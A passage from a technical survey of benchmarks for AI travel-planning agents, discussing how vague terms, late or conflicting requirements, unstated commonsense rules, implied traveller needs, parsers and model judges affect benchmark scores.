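Words of degree, such as "near", "cheap" and "about", need a number before code can test them. The simplest remedy is to put the number in the request. A sample request in *TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is for a trip to Wuxi with a hotel within 10 kilometres of the city centre and restaurants with at least 4.5 stars. Shen, Huang and colleagues wrote more than 80 such phrases and gave each one two functions. One lists every database record that satisfies the phrase, which helps in building tasks, and the other tests whether a given record satisfies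 it. Defining each phrase and its test together makes a mismatch between them less likely.

Builders can instead keep the vague word and accept a range. In TRIP-Bench, for instance, hotel prices can be "around" a target. Which plans pass then depends on the width of the range. Suppose the weekend travellers had asked for a hotel at about $140 a night. With a 10 percent margin, the range is $126 to $154 and only plan C's hotel passes. Widening the margin to 25 percent makes the range $105 to $175, and all three hotels pass. An agent that doesn't know the margin can understand the request correctly and still fail.

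ChinaTravel treats "as close as possible" as a preference instead of a requirement. The code measures the distance and uses it to compare plans, so it needs no cut-off. It compares only plans that meet all the hard constraints.

When a user asks for something vague, such as a "cheap" hotel, the fairest pass-or-fail test gives the agent the number that defines it, either in the request or in its general instructions. The benchmark then no longer tests whether the agent can interpret ordinary speech. To test that, a builder can set up the sandbox so that every sensible reading of the request leads to the same verdict, for example by pricing every hotel at either $60 or $300.

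### Requirements that arrive late or conflict

Real users rarely state all their requirements at the start. Oh and colleagues used 120 TravelPlanner requests, each with a budget and one to three local constraints. In some runs, they gave the model all the constraints at once. In others, they added one or two in later messages, and the model had to revise its plan. They supplied all the travel data with the request, so the model didn't have to search for it. They added constraints but never changed existing ones, which kept every task solvable.

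The table shows how often the final plans kept to the budget.

| Order of the constraints | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 52% | 44% |
| Two messages, budget last | 63% | 67% |
| Two messages, local constraint last | 47% | 45% |
| Three messages, budget last | 62% | 56% |
| Three messages, budget second, local constraint last | 54% | 52% |

Both models did better when the budget came last. Pass rates for local constraints changed much less with the order, staying between 61 and 65 percent whenever there was more than one message. A new room requirement can force a change of hotel and push the trip over a budget it had met before. In every condition, more plans went over budget than came back under it after a new local constraint, by as much as 47 plans to 7.

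A second experiment tested whether models put a fixed budget ahead of an optional wish. In 134 scenarios, the user set a budget and then added a wish, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant a number of times "if possible". Oh and colleagues set the budget too low for the wish, so the right response was to give up the wish and keep to the budget. GPT-4o did so in 10 percent of cases and Llama in 5 percent. Each model granted the wish and broke the budget in about 60 percent of cases. The remaining plans presumably broke the budget without granting the wish, since no plan could satisfy both.

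In this design, the budget must be below the cost of a trip that includes the wish, as Oh and colleagues describe. It must also be above the cost of the cheapest trip without the wish, or no agent can give the right answer. If the weekend travellers wanted a special dinner that cost $30 extra, plan C would cost $820. Their $800 budget would rule out the dinner but still allow the original plan.

TRIP-Bench uses much longer conversations, with up to 15 messages from a user simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2. The user can add requirements, tighten them, withdraw them or return to an earlier version of the plan. A program tracks which requirements are in force at each turn, so the agent isn't penalised for ignoring a withdrawn one. The simulated user must also be reliable, because the agent can't be expected to meet a requirement the user failed to mention. Shen and colleagues had people check 104 of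 the simulated user's messages, and 98 percent were consistent with its instructions.

They score each plan in two ways. A strict pass allows no errors. A loose pass allows one broken user requirement and up to two flaws in the planning, such as an awkward route, though the plan must still be complete and use real places. The best model they tested in early 2026, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, had these results:

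| Tasks | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 2 to 6 requirements | 66% | 49% |
| Medium: 7 to 10 requirements | 55% | 13% |
| Hard: requirements arrive in many small steps | 44% | 14% |
| Hard: user makes impossible demands, then withdraws them | 18% | 0% |
| Hard: user is vague until the agent asks or makes a mistake | 20% | 0% |
| Hard: user switches between two similar trips or merges them | 36% | 10% |

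The gap between the loose and strict scores is large on medium tasks because a plan with ten requirements has many chances to miss one. A plan can pass the loose check even if it breaks the user's limit on hotel prices, so only the strict score shows whether the plan meets the request.

To separate the effect of conversation from that of difficulty, Shen and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 all the requirements in a single message. Its loose score rose from 40 to 46 percent, while its strict score barely changed. Scores improved most on constraints that apply to the whole plan, such as the order of attractions, by about 10 percentage points on average. Scores on local constraints, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, improved little. This fits the results of Oh and colleagues, in which later changes hurt compliance with the budget more than with the room or cuisine requirements.

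The simulated user also helps the agent by pointing out mistakes. When Shen and colleagues turned off this feedback, DeepSeek-V3.2's loose score fell from 40 to 31 percent and its strict score from 11 to 5 percent. A multi-turn score therefore depends partly on how well the simulated user catches mistakes, which makes it hard to compare scores from benchmarks with different simulated users.

### Whether the user would want the plan

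A user might reject a plan even if it meets every stated requirement. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two itineraries that both satisfy the user's constraints, although one wastes time and distance on a badly organised route. Some of these faults break rules that any traveller would take for granted, and a benchmark builder can write commonsense checks for them, but others are a matter of taste.

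Chen and colleagues also wrote two rule-based planners that don't use a language model. One puts the traveller's experience first and may overspend moderately, while the other puts the budget first and drops the user's preferences when a plan costs too much. The budget-first planner stayed within budget for 92 percent of requests, compared with 63 percent for the experience-first planner. But it spent an average of only 137 RMB on meals, compared with 1,427 RMB, and provided the user's preferred cuisine in 57 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent. A benchmark that tested only the budget would rank the budget-first planner higher, even though many travellers would probably prefer the other planner's trips.

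*Trip+* (2026) found a similar gap using a benchmark with 11 traveller profiles and 570 user messages. The benchmark first checks whether the agent chose the right kind of response, then whether the itinerary can be carried out. Agents often lost track of what the user wanted during the conversation or proposed trips that did not match the traveller's profile.

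## Writing unstated rules as commonsense checks

Commonsense checks cover what travellers take for granted, such as a museum being open when they arrive. Benchmark builders can compare a budget check with the wording of the request, but the request doesn't state these commonsense rules, so which plans pass depends on the builders' own idea of a sensible trip.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people may define common sense differently and that TravelPlanner's eight rules rest on their own consensus. They say they would welcome further discussion.

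### Where TravelPlanner's eight rules come from

Only some of the eight rules hold for every traveller. The table sorts them by what a builder could cite to defend a disputed verdict.

| Basis | Rules | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Physical necessity | right city, sensible route, compatible transport | whether anyone could make the journey |
| Database facts | real entities, minimum stay | the record |
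| Bookkeeping | complete plan | the required format |
| Taste | no repeated restaurant, no repeated attraction | the traveller's wishes |

Even whether a rule is physically necessary depends on what the sandbox contains. TravelPlanner's rule against combining a flight with self-driving works because its database has no hire cars. TREK's database has more than 10,000, so the same rule there would reject good plans in which travellers fly to a city and hire a car.

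A minimum stay is specific to one property, so nobody could guess it. The only common sense involved is knowing that guests have to follow the owner's conditions. An agent that plans too short a stay may know this and have overlooked one field in a long record.

The completeness rule exists partly because code can't test a dinner that isn't in the plan, even though a traveller could set out without choosing Saturday's restaurant and find one on the way. Agents need to be told when such a rule doesn't apply. Xie and colleagues explain in the prompt that a dash marks an unnecessary entry and that nothing needs planning after the return to the departure city.

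Repeating a restaurant does no harm, but TravelPlanner would fail plan C if it included breakfast at the same café on both mornings. VeriTrip wouldn't, because its rule against repeats exempts breakfast. DeepPlanning would have no breakfasts to check, because it assumes that guests eat at the hotel.

The sample plan in TravelPlanner's prompt breaks the rule against repeating restaurants. It has breakfast at the Olive Tree Cafe in Charlotte on the second day and lunch there on the third. The sample is there to show the format, and it doesn't match its request either. The request is for a week in Illinois without flights, and the plan is a three-day trip to Charlotte by air. Still, an agent that copied its pattern of meals would fail the task because of a rule that isn't in the basic prompt. A benchmark builder who wants variety can put it in the request ("we'd like to eat somewhere different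 each time"), which makes this preference a hard constraint.

### DeepPlanning's 21 checkpoints

DeepPlanning can test much more than TravelPlanner does because its itineraries give a start and end time for every activity. It groups 21 checkpoints into eight dimensions, and a plan earns credit for a dimension only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

| Dimension | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Route consistency | valid trip length; return to the start; connected journeys between cities |
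| Sandbox compliance | hotels, attractions, meals and transport that all exist in the database |
| Itinerary structure | an identifiable hotel; days that end there; enough meals; enough attractions |
| Time feasibility | no overlapping activities; reasonable transfer times |
| Business hours | attractions open; restaurants serving; no visits on closing days |
| Duration | reasonable time at attractions; reasonable time for meals |
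| Cost accuracy | costs added up correctly |
| Diversity | varied meals; varied attractions |

Zhang and colleagues chose numbers to define words such as "enough" and "reasonable". A meal lasts between one and two hours. A full day of sightseeing includes lunch and dinner, and typically either two attractions or at least four hours at a major one. Travellers who arrive before 10:00 need both meals, while those who arrive between 10:00 and 15:00 need only dinner. A visit to an attraction must last between the minimum and maximum times in the attraction's record. If a gallery's maximum were three hours, a plan that gave an art student the whole day there would fail.

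The grouping also affects what a score means. Itinerary structure covers both a place to sleep and the number of meals, so a plan with no hotel loses the same credit as a plan that skips one lunch. The cost dimension tests the agent's arithmetic rather than the trip, since travellers could follow an itinerary with the wrong total, though they might run out of money. A builder has to look at each checkpoint separately to find out how many plans are unworkable and how many only break a convention.

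### Opening hours and travel time in TREK

TREK has fewer timing rules and defines them exactly. A visit passes if it falls within the attraction's opening hours and lasts at least the recorded minimum or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. Qi and colleagues set the 60-minute cap because some of their reference plans would have failed without it. A visit with no start time counts as a violation, so agents can't pass the check by leaving times out.

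For two events on the same day, the checker works out the straight-line distance *d* between them in kilometres. It then calculates the least time, in minutes, that the plan must leave for the journey:

```
surface = the larger of 45 and (15 + d)
air     = 180 + 60 × d / 700
minimum = the smaller of surface and air
```

The assumed time for surface travel is the driving time at 60 kilometres an hour plus a 15-minute buffer, with a minimum total of 45 minutes. For air travel, it is the flying time at 700 kilometres an hour plus three hours for getting to, through and out of airports. Under these assumptions, surface travel is faster up to about 180 kilometres.

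Suppose a traveller leaves a museum at 11:00 to visit a castle 100 kilometres away. The journey takes 15 + 100 = 115 minutes by surface and 180 + 60 × 100 / 700, or about 189 minutes, by air. The minimum is therefore 115 minutes, so a plan that starts the castle visit at 12:55 passes, while one that starts it at 12:30 fails.

Anyone can reproduce this result, but the numbers in the formula are choices, and they make the rule too strict for neighbouring sights and can make it too lenient for distant ones. If the next stop is a gallery 500 metres away, the plan can't start that visit until 11:45, although the walk takes less than ten minutes. For a stop 300 kilometres away, the formula gives the flying time of 206 minutes, even if no flight connects the two places. By road, the journey would take 315 minutes at TREK's own speed.

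### One list or two

Xu and colleagues reject the division into commonsense and hard constraints because, they argue, a good travel plan has to satisfy both at once. VeriTrip therefore has a single list of 14 constraints. It includes the user's budget and dates, along with rules requiring connected journeys, enough beds, a hotel for every night and no repeated attractions. Another rule limits local transport to 35 percent of activity time on full days. VeriTrip lists five preferences separately: transport between cities, transport within them, room type, food and must-see attractions.

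A traveller needs a plan that passes every check, and benchmarks that list stated and unstated rules separately already require this in their final pass rates. Keeping the lists separate helps to explain failures, because a single score hides whether the agent broke a rule it was given or one it had to infer. An agent that exceeds the budget was told the limit, whereas an agent that fills half the day with bus rides may never have considered that a problem.

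Merging the lists also doesn't remove the builders' judgement about what is essential. VeriTrip treats leaving out a sight the user asked for as a missed preference, but treats putting 40 percent of a day into local transport as a broken constraint. Many users would consider the missing sight the worse mistake. The budget rule is also inconsistent, since the written list allows a 10 percent overspend and the code that Xu and colleagues print allows 50 percent.

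### Needs implied by who is travelling

Some unstated requirements depend on the traveller. A family with a baby may need a cot, and a wheelchair user needs a way into the building. TREK's requests name up to three of 13 traveller types:

- people travelling with children, with pets, as a couple or as a woman alone
- elderly, disabled, business, luxury and fast-paced budget travellers
- people on a road trip, and those interested in nightlife, food or photography

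Qi and colleagues wrote lists of suitable facilities for these types, with separate lists for hotels, attractions and hire cars. A booking generally passes if it has any one facility on the relevant list. Here are five of the types:

| Traveller type | Hotel has any one of | Attraction has any one of |
|---|---|---|
| With children | child-friendly rooms, baby cots, stroller storage, diaper tables, nursing rooms | family restrooms, nursing rooms |
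| With pets | pet-friendly rooms, pet rest areas, pet beds, durable flooring | pet-friendly areas, water stations, rest zones |
| Elderly | elevators, grab bars, medical contacts, dietary breakfast options | wheelchair rental, benches or rest areas |
| Disabled | accessible entrances, ramps or lifts, adapted rooms or bathrooms, Braille signage | ramps, elevators, wheelchair rental, accessible restrooms |
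| Business | high-speed Wi-Fi, business center, meeting rooms, laundry, printing | high-speed Wi-Fi |

The checker tests every combination of traveller type, kind of booking and city where the travellers stay. If the plan includes several attractions in a city, only the best match counts. Luxury travellers also need a five-star hotel. For food lovers, a hotel passes if its restaurant rating is at least 4.0. The plan meets the travellers' implied needs only if every combination passes.

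GPT-5.6 failed the check for implied needs on 53.7 percent of the tasks to which the check applied. Its next most common failure, on travel times, affected 13.3 percent. Implied needs were among the two most common failures for all 15 agents, and Qi and colleagues call them the "universal bottleneck".

They also concede that no survey supports the specific lists. Their sources show that each group exists and what its broad concerns are, but not, for example, what share of pet owners needs a pet relief area. Some of the evidence is thin even for the broader claims. The figures on women travelling alone come from an industry compilation with no explanation of its sampling, and the evidence that business travellers need good Wi-Fi comes from a 2013 survey.

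### Inconsiderate agents or arbitrary lists

One reading of the 53.7 percent is that agents don't give enough thought to the traveller. Qi and colleagues tell them in the prompt that each traveller type has concrete needs, that the score depends on meeting those needs, and that they should work out which facilities are right. The search tools can filter by facility, and every result lists all of a place's facilities. One suitable facility is usually enough, and the reference plan proves that suitable bookings exist within the budget. So an agent that books a hotel with no pet facilities for a guest with a dog has ignored information it had.

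The other reading is that agents fail to guess which rules Qi and colleagues wrote down. An attraction passes the check for families if it has a nursing room, but a playground doesn't count, although Qi and colleagues mention playgrounds when they explain the purpose of the category. They also mention ground-floor rooms and roll-in showers for elderly travellers, but neither is on the list of hotel features. A business traveller's plan fails if none of its attractions in a city has high-speed Wi-Fi, though an agent might reasonably conclude that someone visiting a cathedral after a meeting doesn't need it.

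The lists can also pass an inconsiderate booking. A hotel with durable flooring passes for a traveller with pets even if it has no pet-friendly rooms, and Braille signage is enough for a hotel to pass for a wheelchair user. The failure rate can therefore overcount or undercount inconsiderate plans.

The pass rate is also a poor guide to how often an individual booking is unsuitable. A trip to two cities for two traveller types usually has eight combinations to satisfy for hotels and attractions alone. An agent that got each one right 91 percent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all eight on 47 percent of trips. GPT-5.6 passed 46.3 percent of the tasks, so it may well have made a suitable choice in most of its bookings.

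Both readings predict a high failure rate, so telling them apart requires examining the failed bookings as well as the published scores. If most of the hotels had nothing useful for the guest, the agents were inconsiderate, but if many had a roll-in shower or a play area, the lists were too narrow. People from the groups concerned could judge the bookings without knowing the checker's verdicts. Qi and colleagues leave human ratings of the agents' plans to future work.

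A benchmark can reduce the guesswork by giving the agent evidence about a particular traveller. In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) give the agent a history of about 40 clicks, saved places and bookings, from which it has to infer what the user likes. They drew 14 preference attributes from the anonymised logs of a large Chinese travel platform, then had a language model role-play users with chosen preferences and generate their histories. Misleading entries appear only among the clicks, so the saved places and bookings always reflect the user's true preferences.

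In this design, an agent that misses a preference has misread evidence available to it. But past behaviour is better evidence of habits than of new needs. A long history of booking cheap hotels, for example, wouldn't show that the traveller had recently started using a wheelchair.

### The retired pairs

Qi and colleagues have withdrawn a hand-written list of 19 pairs of traveller types that they had considered incompatible. The list ruled out, for example, a disabled traveller who enjoys nightlife, an elderly woman travelling alone and a business traveller with a pet.

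Qi and colleagues then audited all 105,335 hotels, attractions and hire cars in the database. For each forbidden pair, between 2,327 and 6,269 of these records had facilities for both types. The median for permitted pairs was 5,529, so the forbidden pairs looked much like the permitted ones. Several forbidden pairs also encoded stereotypes about age, disability or gender. They retired the list because it would have penalised agents for correct plans.

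They now exclude only combinations that contradict the party size, such as a solo traveller in a group of four, and the combination of budget and luxury travel. Two of the original 19 pairs remain excluded for these reasons.

The audit worked because records in the database could disprove the claim that two types were incompatible. Scripts generated those records, so the counts aren't evidence about real hotels, but a feasibility rule only has to be true in the sandbox. The facility lists are harder to test. Counting generated records can't show whether parents care more about nursing rooms or playgrounds, so a builder has to ask parents.

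### Whether to tell agents the rules

The four benchmarks differ in how much they disclose:

| Benchmark | What the agent learns from the prompt | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | use only the supplied data; follow common sense | most of the eight rules |
| DeepPlanning | most of the rules, often with their thresholds | facts in the records, such as limited seats |
| TREK | rules on opening hours, travel time and sightseeing in each overnight city | the facility lists |
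| VeriTrip | the output format; a duty to use the tools | most of the 14 constraints |

TravelPlanner also discloses more of its rules in some prompts than in others. The prompt for agents that plan by alternating between reasoning and acting includes the rule that meals and attractions should be diverse, which the basic prompt omits. Differences in score between agents given the two prompts may therefore partly reflect whether they were told this rule.

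An undisclosed rule tests both whether the agent thinks of the rule and whether it can make a plan that follows it. That is fair for rules everyone knows, such as not being able to visit a closed museum. But withholding VeriTrip's 35 percent limit on local transport mainly tests whether the agent's idea of a tiring day happens to match the benchmark builders'.

A disclosed rule tests whether an agent can follow it while handling the rest of the task. DeepPlanning's "commonsense score" mostly measures this, because Zhang and colleagues give agents the rules and tell them that their plans will be evaluated on them. Agents still break the rules. In failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, Zhang and colleagues found problems including overlapping activities, which the prompt forbids. They also cite an attempt to book four people on a flight with two tickets left. The prompt has no rule about this,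 but the search results show how many seats remain.

The rules disclosed to agents also have to match the rules the checker applies. Qi and colleagues tell agents that the length of a visit should match the attraction's recorded duration, but the checker never requires more than 60 minutes. If the recorded duration is longer than that, an agent that follows the instruction will pass this check but have less time for the rest of the day than an agent that schedules only 60 minutes.

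A rule's basis is a good guide to whether benchmark builders should state it. They can leave physical necessities unstated and let agents find database facts in the records. They should state bookkeeping conventions and any threshold they chose themselves, such as TREK's 45-minute minimum between neighbouring sights. They should put matters of taste in the user's request.

### Telling ignorance from inability

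An agent that breaks an undisclosed rule may not know the rule, or may know it and fail to apply it. TREK provides some evidence on the second possibility, because agents can call a free tool that returns the exact minimum travel time between two places. Qwen3-Next-80B called it on 95.6 percent of tasks, more than any other agent, and still failed the travel-time check on 93.8 percent. Grok-4.3 called it on 1.5 percent of tasks but failed the check less often, on 76.2 percent.

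Some of Qwen3-Next's failures may have nothing to do with scheduling, because for about a third of the solvable tasks it either wrongly judged the task impossible or returned no usable answer. Even if all of those count as travel-time failures, about nine in ten of its remaining plans broke the rule. Qi and colleagues conclude that the agent had access to the rule but couldn't produce a schedule that followed it. That is probably right, but a single call counts as using the tool on a task, so the agent may have looked up one journey and guessed the others.

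A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same tasks under different conditions:

- Rule withheld: the prompt asks only for a workable plan.
- Rule stated: the prompt also includes the rule under test.
- Feedback: the agent can submit a draft and learn which rule it breaks.
- Recall: the agent lists what a workable plan must satisfy, without writing one.
- Recognition: the agent looks for the mistake in somebody else's plan.

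Plan A booked two nights at a hotel with a three-night minimum. If the agent stops making this mistake once the prompt mentions minimum stays, it either didn't know the rule or hadn't thought of it, and the recall test would help show which. If it spots the mistake in another plan but keeps making it in its own, it knows the rule but loses track of it while planning. The experimenters should add one rule at a time, because a long list might distract the agent. They should also put an irrelevant instruction of the same length in the prompt that withholds the rule.

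The first two conditions would largely settle the dispute over implied needs. Qi and colleagues could rerun TREK with the facility lists in the prompt and everything else unchanged. If GPT-5.6's failure rate fell from 53.7 percent to about 13 percent, most of the difficulty would have been in guessing the lists. If it stayed near 50 percent, the agent would be failing to book facilities that it knew the traveller needed.

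## Reading the agent's answer: parsers, fixed formats and model judges

A checker needs to know which hotel a plan uses on which night, but an agent may write only "we'd stay put on Saturday". Benchmark builders handle this with parsers, fixed formats or model judges, each of which can make a sound plan fail for reasons unrelated to planning.

| How the benchmark reads a plan | Examples | What can wrongly count against the agent | How to measure it |
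|---|---|---|---|
| A language model extracts the fields | TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning | a detail that the parser drops or changes | compare parsed plans with hand-labelled ones |
| The agent fills in a fixed structure | TREK | a misnamed field, a broken file, no submission | count malformed and missing submissions separately |
| A language model judges the text | TravelBench | a mistaken or inconsistent verdict | judge the same answers again, and compare with people |

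### Extracting the fields with a model

DeepPlanning uses Qwen-Plus-2507 as its parser, and TravelPlanner uses GPT-4-Turbo. The parser's mistakes can change the verdict, even though it doesn't decide whether the plan is feasible.

Suppose plan C, the feasible plan for the weekend trip, names the hotel for Friday and puts "same hotel" for Saturday. If the parser leaves Saturday blank, the plan wrongly fails the completeness check. Conversely, if the agent forgot to book Saturday night and the parser copied Friday's hotel into the gap, an incomplete plan would pass.

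Small error rates add up, because an itinerary with a time and place for every activity can easily have 40 fields. A parser that got each field right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 right in only 67 percent of plans. Some wrong fields don't affect the verdict, so a benchmark builder should measure how often parsing changes the result:

```
p = true share of plans that are feasible
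f = share of feasible plans that fail after parsing
g = share of infeasible plans that pass after parsing

observed pass rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g
```

Suppose parsing errors cause 10 percent of an agent's feasible plans to fail (*f*) and 1 percent of its infeasible plans to pass (*g*). If 40 percent of its plans are feasible, its observed pass rate is 36.6 percent. To estimate *f* and *g*, the builder can have people fill in the fields by hand for a sample of plans, run the checker on both the hand-labelled and parsed versions, and count the verdicts that differ. The sample should include plans from every agent and in every language, since a parser may be more accurate on one agent's layout than on another's.

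A weak agent produces few feasible plans, so a random sample of its work provides little evidence about *f*. The builder can add reference plans rewritten in the style of each agent. These plans are known to pass, so if one fails after an accurate rewrite, the parser caused the failure.

Parsing errors matter even more when an agent uses the score to choose its answer. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) ran DeepPlanning with a method that tries up to five plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Claude Haiku parses each travel plan during the search, and any plan it fails to parse scores zero. The search can therefore discard a good plan because of how the agent wrote it. In the shopping tasks, a language model scores each cart during the search, and if the call to that model fails, the cart gets 0.5 instead of zero. Both defaults grade the agent on a fault in the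 scoring software. For a benchmark's final results, it is fairer to rerun the failed step and report any answers that still can't be scored.

### Asking the agent for a fixed structure

TREK needs no parser because the agent submits its plan in a fixed structure that the checker reads directly. An agent with a sound plan can still fail because it puts a date in the wrong format or never submits the plan, as Nova-Pro often did. Such failures would matter if the agent had to send its plans to booking software, but they are weak evidence of how well it plans.

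Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Forty plans pass, 40 fail the checks and 20 are malformed. The final pass rate is 40 percent, and the pass rate among readable plans is 50 percent. The second figure may overstate the agent's ability, because the malformed plans may have been for the hardest tasks. If all 20 had been readable, the final pass rate would have been between 40 and 60 percent.

The builder can narrow that range by returning the formatting error and allowing one resubmission, without commenting on the plan. If six of the 20 then pass, formatting errors had lowered the agent's score by at least six points. Whether or not resubmission is allowed, the builder should report the share of tasks with a readable plan, often called the delivery rate, beside the pass rate.

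A fixed format can also raise scores, because an empty field for Saturday's hotel prompts the agent to book one. An agent that writes complete plans in this format may leave things out when it talks to a traveller.

*Trip+* fixes the format of only one part of the answer, a label that marks each response as a plan, a request for clarification or a report that no solution exists. The benchmark scores the itinerary only if a plan was the right kind of response. It then converts the plan into a structured record for the coded checks.

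Qwen3.5-122B gave the expected kind of response in only 34 percent of turns, compared with 85 percent for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B. But the plans that were scored had similar feasibility scores, 0.69 and 0.74 out of 1. Such a large gap in response rates between related models may come partly from formatting. The published accuracy doesn't distinguish missing labels from wrong decisions, so a builder who uses labels should count the two separately.

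### How language and format change scores

*Can LLMs Truly Plan?* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses 204 travel requests written in Korean, English and a mathematical notation. Each answer must follow one pattern, as in "Days 1–3: Visit Paris for 3 days", and a text-matching script compares it with a stored plan. The study varies the format of the request, not the answer, although Cheng and colleagues cite it as evidence about output formats.

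Language made little difference to the 11 commercial models, which scored 0.71 percentage points higher in English than in Korean on average. Six of them scored exactly the same in both languages, which would be an unusual number of ties if the runs were independent. The 11 open models scored 3.3 points higher in English on average, but an average can hide a large effect on one model. Qwen3-32B scored 46.6 percent in English and 26.0 percent in Korean.

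Nine of the 11 commercial models did better with requests in mathematical notation than with requests in Korean. GPT-4o rose from 3.4 to 14.2 percent. Jung and colleagues conclude that structured input helps models plan. The notation may also have helped by removing an ambiguity about travel days. It defines a five-day stay as the departure date minus the arrival date plus one, so a travel day clearly counts for both cities.

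That convention can greatly affect scores. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) inspected answers to the trip-planning tasks in NATURAL PLAN, which counts travel days the same way, and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only for the city of departure. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 5.3 percent on these tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4 percent. If GPT-5.4 counts days as its predecessors did, much of that gap comes from how it counts travel days rather than from a difference in planning ability.

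DeepPlanning has the same 120 travel tasks in Chinese and English. Xiao and colleagues report the share of plans that passed every check when each model simply alternated between reasoning and calling tools:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.5% | 6.7% |

Sonnet would rank first on a benchmark in English and last on one in Chinese. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models learned different amounts of each language in training. The parser could also contribute, because DeepPlanning uses a separate conversion prompt for each language. It can't be failing on every Chinese plan, since Qwen3.6-27B passed 29.2 percent of the Chinese tasks with the search method, and it must have read many of Sonnet's, since they earned 65.7 percent on the commonsense score. But it might still lose one or two details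 per plan, which is enough to fail the whole task. Hand-labelling a few dozen of Sonnet's failed Chinese plans would show how much of the gap comes from parsing.

Shao and colleagues translated ChinaTravel into English and concluded that its difficulty doesn't depend on language. An agent that used only a language model passed 2 percent of the easy English tasks and none of the 154 written by people. With scores that close to zero, an effect of language would be very hard to detect.

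The effect of output format needs a more direct test. An experimenter could give one agent the same requests in the same language, asking for free text in one condition and fixed fields in the other. People would then label both sets of plans so that parsing mistakes didn't affect the comparison.

### Judging the same plans three times

A benchmark can have a language model read the plan and give the verdict, instead of extracting fields from it. La Malfa and colleagues did this to evaluate a system in which language models translate a request into PDDL, a formal planning language, and a conventional planning program solves it. They compared GPT-5.4 alone with GPT-5.4 inside the system, on tasks from NATURAL PLAN and from PlanBench, a set of formal puzzles about moving blocks and delivering goods. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference plan.

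La Malfa and colleagues tested the judge by having it evaluate the same outputs three times. The "range" columns show the difference between the highest and lowest success rates, in percentage points.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | Range | With the system | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 6 | 90.0% | 10 |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Disguised block puzzles | 33.3% | 6 | 100% | 0 |
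| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 7 | 100% | 0 |
| Office meetings | 82.9% | 5.2 | 85.3% | 2 |
| Meeting friends | 85.3% | 12 | 81.3% | 8 |
| Trips | 5.3% | 2 | 3.3% | 6 |

The average range was 6.8 points for GPT-5.4 alone and 3.7 for the system. With 50 problems per task, a range of 12 points means the judge changed its verdict on at least six answers. Code that tested the same structured plans three times would return the same verdicts.

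The judge is reliable enough to show that the system helps with logistics, where the gain is 51 points and the range is at most 10. On the task of meeting friends, the four-point difference between the approaches is smaller than the range for either one, so it doesn't show which is better. The range is zero in three cases, but every answer in those cases was correct, so they don't show that the judge would be consistent on a mix of good and bad plans.

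La Malfa and colleagues also warn that a judge may fail to recognise a correct solution to a problem it can't solve. Working alone, GPT-5-mini solved only 24 percent of the tasks about meeting friends. The verdicts varied even though the reference plan should have made judging easier than solving. The judge may also reject a workable plan that differs from the reference plan. La Malfa and colleagues suggest asking for a formatted answer that a program can test.

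### A rubric and a second judge

Cheng and colleagues use a model judge in TravelBench because no single set of rules would cover all of its real requests. Besides itineraries, users ask for places along a route or a comparison of several options, and some have a conversation with the agent first.

Gemini 3 Flash rates each response from 1 to 5 on its reasoning and planning, its use of the information it found, and its presentation. Conversations get a fourth rating for how well the agent dealt with the user, including whether its questions were worth asking. The same model then acts as a second judge. It looks for ratings that are too generous and gives its own score from 1 to 5. Code adds a penalty for invalid tool calls, such as calls with a missing field:

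```
score = (average rating − 1) / 4
        × second judge's score / 5
        × (1 − share of tool calls that were invalid)
```

For example, ratings of 4, 5 and 4 give 0.83. A 4 from the second judge lowers this to 0.67, and one invalid call in ten lowers it to 0.60.

The second judge lowered the scores for 3.3 percent of 1,500 sampled responses, mostly because the first judge had missed invented information. It can't raise scores, so it can't correct scores that the first judge set too low. Since both judges are the same model, they may also overlook the same mistakes.

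The tool penalty can change the agents' ranking. MiniMax-M2 scored 78.4 out of 100 in conversations before the penalty, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 75.2. But 15.4 percent of its calls were invalid, and its final score was 66.8, below GPT-5.1's 71.3. Cheng and colleagues publish the scores before and after the penalty, so readers can see how much of the difference comes from badly formed calls.

When Cheng and colleagues judged the same responses from four agents three times, the standard deviation of each agent's overall score was at most 0.02 points out of 100. GPT-5-mini's judgments varied far more in La Malfa and colleagues' experiment. TravelBench sets the judge's randomness to zero and averages graded ratings over 1,000 requests, whereas the other experiment counted right-or-wrong verdicts on 50 problems at a time. Rerunning the agents produced standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.81 points, so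 the agents varied much more than the judge.

A judge could give consistent ratings and still overlook the same invented museum every time, so accuracy needs a separate test. In conversations, the first judge's ratings differed from people's by 0.52 points on average, about as much as people's ratings differed from one another (0.48). On a scale from 1 to 5, a difference of half a point still makes the rating of a single response imprecise. Cheng and colleagues add that scores are directly comparable only if they come from the same judge model.

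### Four judges and a simulated traveller

In Trip+, code checks feasibility, the user's stated requirements and some preferences. If the traveller wants a relaxed pace, for instance, the itinerary gets full marks for up to three attractions on the busiest day, half marks for four and none for five or more. Language models then play the traveller and go through the itinerary activity by activity, rating physical comfort, environmental comfort, schedule, budget and match with preferences from 1 to 5 and skipping any criteria that don't apply.

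Four small models from the Qwen, Gemini, GPT and Claude families do the judging, and the benchmark takes the median of their scores. One unusually harsh or generous judge therefore has little influence. Trip+ includes three tests of the judges:

- Ranking: each pair of judges ranked the 18 agents, and the average rank correlation was 0.652, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Qwen and Gemini agreed most, at 0.866.
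- Consistency: Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a group of raters scores the same things, was 0.833 out of 1.
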